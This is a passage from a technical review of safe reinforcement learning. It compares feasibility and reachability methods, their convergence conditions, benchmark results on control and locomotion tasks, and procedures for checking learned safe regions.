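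The same argument as for Fisac's discounted equation shows that the equation for Y is a contraction for a fixed policy, and that the equation for Q is a contraction for a fixed Y. But in the coupled update, Y depends on the policy, which depends on Q. Suppose the current guesses of Q for returning and continuing are both 0. An arbitrarily small change in them then decides which action the policy takes. Departing from the depot has a safety value of 1.1 and an updated Q of 1.00 if the policy returns, but −0.36 and −0.22 if it continues. A contraction cannot turn an arbitrarily small change into a jump of this size, so the coupled update is not a contraction in this example. Rao and colleagues say only that their analysis does not guarantee a contraction.

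The method therefore uses two learning speeds. The step sizes for Y and Q at update n are β_n and α_n, and α_n/β_n must go to zero. For example, β_n = 1/n^0.6 and α_n = 1/n satisfy the conditions, and after 100,000 updates the step for Q is 1% of the step for Y. The policy then changes slowly enough for Y to track the policy's safety value. Where several policies tie, Y may keep moving between their values, and the proof averages over this movement.

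Rao and colleagues prove that, in finite models and under strong conditions, the reward value converges to the best value among safe policies. The estimates must stay bounded, and every action that can leave the feasible region must have a safety value clearly below zero. The second condition excludes cases in which discounting or averaging hides a violation, such as the van's 1% chance of slipping onto the ice. The proof also assumes that the estimates eventually come close to the set of values whose best actions are safe. They are then drawn into this set and stay there, but the theorem does not show that they come close to it from every starting point.

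### Comparing rewards with margins

The joint value also compares quantities that may have different units, such as rewards per step and metres from an obstacle. Suppose a robot can follow one of two safe routes forever, with γ = 0.9. Route A earns 1 per step with a margin of 1, and route B earns 0.5 per step with a margin of 3. In an ordinary MDP, A would be worth 10 and B would be worth 5. In the joint equation, the margins limit these values to 1.00 for A and 2.75 for B, so the robot chooses B even though it earns half as much.

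The remedy is to multiply all margins by a scale K. Here the robot chooses A once K exceeds about 5.4, and from K = 11 onward the margins no longer limit either value. Rao and colleagues prove that in general it is enough to have

K ≥ (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ),

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy has in a feasible state, before scaling. For the two routes the formula gives exactly 11. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, it gives 10,100.

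In continuous models, feasible states can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so δ may be zero and no finite K is guaranteed to be enough. The joint value then falls short of the best safe value by at most the return lost by keeping a safety value of (2 − γ)R_max/((1 − γ)K) everywhere. Raising K shrinks this margin, but Rao and colleagues warn that a large K can make training numerically unstable. In practice they tune K by hand and make it as large as they can.

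### Results for feasible policy iteration

Yang and colleagues' gridworld experiments are the closest to their theory, because the agent stores its values in tables, although it still learns from samples. In one of the four tasks, the agent has to push a box out of the way without pushing it into a corner, and in another it must avoid a square that triggers a punishment half the time. The feasibility version of Q-learning excludes every action that its cost table marks as infeasible, then chooses the remaining action with the highest reward value. Over five seeds, it quickly reached zero violations and the best return on all four tasks. Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier converged more slowly and oscillated, because the multiplier has to grow until the cost outweighs the reward.

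They trained policies on four control tasks, using networks and three seeds, and tested each policy from a grid of feasible starting states. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation and, in brackets, the normalised return. A normalised return of 0 matches the return of a controller that plans far ahead with a known model, and −1 matches that of a random policy.

| Method | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
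|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 (−0.01) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.10) | 0 (−0.03) |
| CPO | 4.2 (0.17) | 100 (−17.56) | 0 (−0.04) | 0 (−0.06) |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.22) | 0 (−0.59) | 8.9 (−5.81) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 (−1.54) | 8.7 (−0.36) | 2.9 (−0.62) | 100 (−94.34) |
| SAC with a barrier function | 4.2 (−0.07) | 0 (−3.84) | 8.7 (−1.34) | 31.1 (−28.43) |

Only feasible policy iteration avoided violations on all four tasks. SAC-Lagrangian also avoided them on lane keeping and achieved a slightly higher return there, as did CPO on the pendulum. The barrier functions were designed by hand, so the results in the last row may reflect poor choices of function more than a weakness of the approach.

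The percentages also suggest that the grids were small, since 4.17% in cruise control is one state in 24 and 8.70% in lane keeping is two in 23. Three seeds on 23 states make 69 episodes. If these were random draws, zero violations would still be compatible with a true violation rate of about 4%, at 95% confidence.

On four robot navigation tasks from Safety Gym, Yang and colleagues report near-zero violations and returns comparable to or higher than the other methods', again over three seeds. They describe CPO as highly unsafe on three of these tasks and SAC-Lagrangian as highly unsafe on two. They give these results only as training curves. They also plotted the learned region at several stages of training on the control tasks. It grew towards S*, but a few snapshots are not enough to show that no state ever left the region between them.

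### Results for reachability and the joint operator

Yu and colleagues first tested their reachability method on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the agent controls. Position and speed had to stay between −5 and 5, with an acceleration of at most 0.5. The learned feasible region closely matched the one from a numerical solver. In a quadrotor task with an altitude limit, the reachability method learned to fly without violations over five runs and tracked its path accurately. A version with a barrier function was also safe but only flew horizontally. The reachability method had more violations early in training, though, because it explores the boundary of the feasible region.

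Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC, a neural version of the joint operator, on 11 simulated locomotion and balancing tasks in which an adversary disturbs the robot. They trained five seeds and ran each 300 times. The table gives the mean reward on four of the tasks, with the mean cost per episode in brackets. The safety filter is a separately trained policy that overrides the task policy near the boundary.

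| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant with a speed limit | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |

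JointSAC's mean cost was at most 0.03 on every task, and it had the highest mean reward on six of the 11. On four of the other five, the method with the highest reward had more violations than JointSAC. The cost of 152.87 has a standard deviation of 341 across five seeds, which is consistent with one seed having a cost of about 760 and the other four being close to zero.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the guarantee that the agent stays in the feasible region. The mean cost of 0.03 is very good compared with the baselines, but the theory guarantees zero cost in the tabular case.

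### When safe actions are far apart

A car heading for an obstacle may be able to pass it on the left or the right but not drive straight on. Many learning algorithms use a Gaussian policy, which draws actions from a bell curve around one average. Such a policy has to settle on one side, because an average between left and right leads into the obstacle. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) instead uses a diffusion policy, which can spread its actions over both sides. In one test, the same policy flew a quadrotor around either side of the obstacles from nearly identical starting points.

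The training target gives a direction in which to adjust each action:

- If the state and the action both seem feasible, the target follows the gradient of the reward critic.
- If the state seems infeasible, the target moves the action towards a lower worst future margin.

To decide whether a state is feasible, the agent needs the lowest safety value over all actions. It estimates this value from one action of the current policy and several random variations of that action. If the safety critic is accurate, checking only some of the actions can make a feasible state look infeasible, but not the reverse. On a quadrotor task, increasing the number of candidate actions from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but left the quadrotor further from its target.

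Li and colleagues also prove that if the safety critic's error never exceeds ε, an agent that requires a value of −ε or less, rather than 0 or less, will never treat an infeasible state or action as feasible. But they do not know ε for a trained network, and their experiments keep the threshold at 0.

The paper compares Safe Score Matching with several other methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, using five seeds. On the half-cheetah, Safe Score Matching earned a reward of 2,754 with a mean cost of 0.0. CAL and ALGD earned slightly less reward, with costs of 28.3 and 42.0. Both were trained with a limit of 25 on expected cost, so their costs should be judged against that limit rather than zero. On the swimmer, Safe Score Matching again had the lowest cost, 0.5, but ALGD earned more reward with a cost of 6.5.

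This comparison also independently tests the reachability method of Yu and colleagues. With two of the method's five seeds, the half-cheetah exceeded the speed limit at almost every step, and the mean cost was 392. The method's good results on the quadrotor therefore do not carry over to every task.

On each of three flight tasks, Safe Score Matching had the best result on at least one measure of task performance. However, on the task where a quadrotor follows a circle within a narrow altitude band, it classified the fewest starting states as safe. RESPO, another reachability method, classified more states as safe on that task, and a larger share of them were actually safe.

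### Checking a learned region

A designer can test a learned region by simulating the policy from a grid of starting states and comparing the outcomes with the network's predictions. Li and colleagues use three measures. Coverage is the share of all states that the network classifies as safe. Precision is the share of these states that turn out to be safe, and the false-safe rate is the share that do not. For example, if the network classifies 600 of 1,000 states as safe and 12 of these lead to a violation, coverage is 60%, precision is 98% and the false-safe rate is 2%. Reporting coverage is important because a network that accepts only a few very safe states can have a false-safe rate of zero.

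Simulating the policy shows only which states that policy keeps safe. To find out whether the region is smaller than it could be, the designer needs an independent estimate of S*. For the double integrator, the designer can calculate S* by hand. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v², so at position 1 the highest feasible speed towards the limit at 5 is 2. For larger systems, a planning controller with a long horizon can approximate S*.

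Most errors are likely to be near the boundary, and a coarse grid can miss them all. For example, the car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop. If the learned boundary is 2 metres too close to the wall at every speed, a grid with a point every 5 metres and every 5 m/s, up to 20 m/s, contains no state that the network wrongly accepts. At 20 m/s, the error affects distances between 38 and 40 metres, and the nearest grid points are at 35 and 40. A better test adds states where the network's value is close to the threshold.

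The simulations also have to be long enough. At γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 on the decay function misses violations more than 229 steps away, so a 200-step test cannot reveal any of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 extends the detection range to 458 steps. If many states then drop out of the feasible region, the designer should run longer simulations from them to see whether they are dangerous or the network is just imprecise. The designer can also retrain with a higher γ. States that are feasible at 0.99 but not at 0.995 may lead to violations too distant to detect at 0.99.

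Averages over seeds can hide a complete failure, as they did for the half-cheetah, so the designer should measure the false-safe rate separately for each seed. The designer should also repeat the test at several points in training and count the states that were safe earlier but no longer are. If the designer chooses the best of these versions, it should be tested again on new starting states, since its good result may be partly luck. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of starting states are false-safe, about 3,000 random starting states must pass without a violation.

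The same tests should be run with changed dynamics, because a region learned in one simulator can be wrong in another. If wet brakes reduce the car's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 to 50 metres, and every state at that speed with a distance between the two becomes infeasible. A delay of 0.1 seconds before braking adds another 2 metres. Friction, mass, sensor noise and delay are worth varying, both separately and together.
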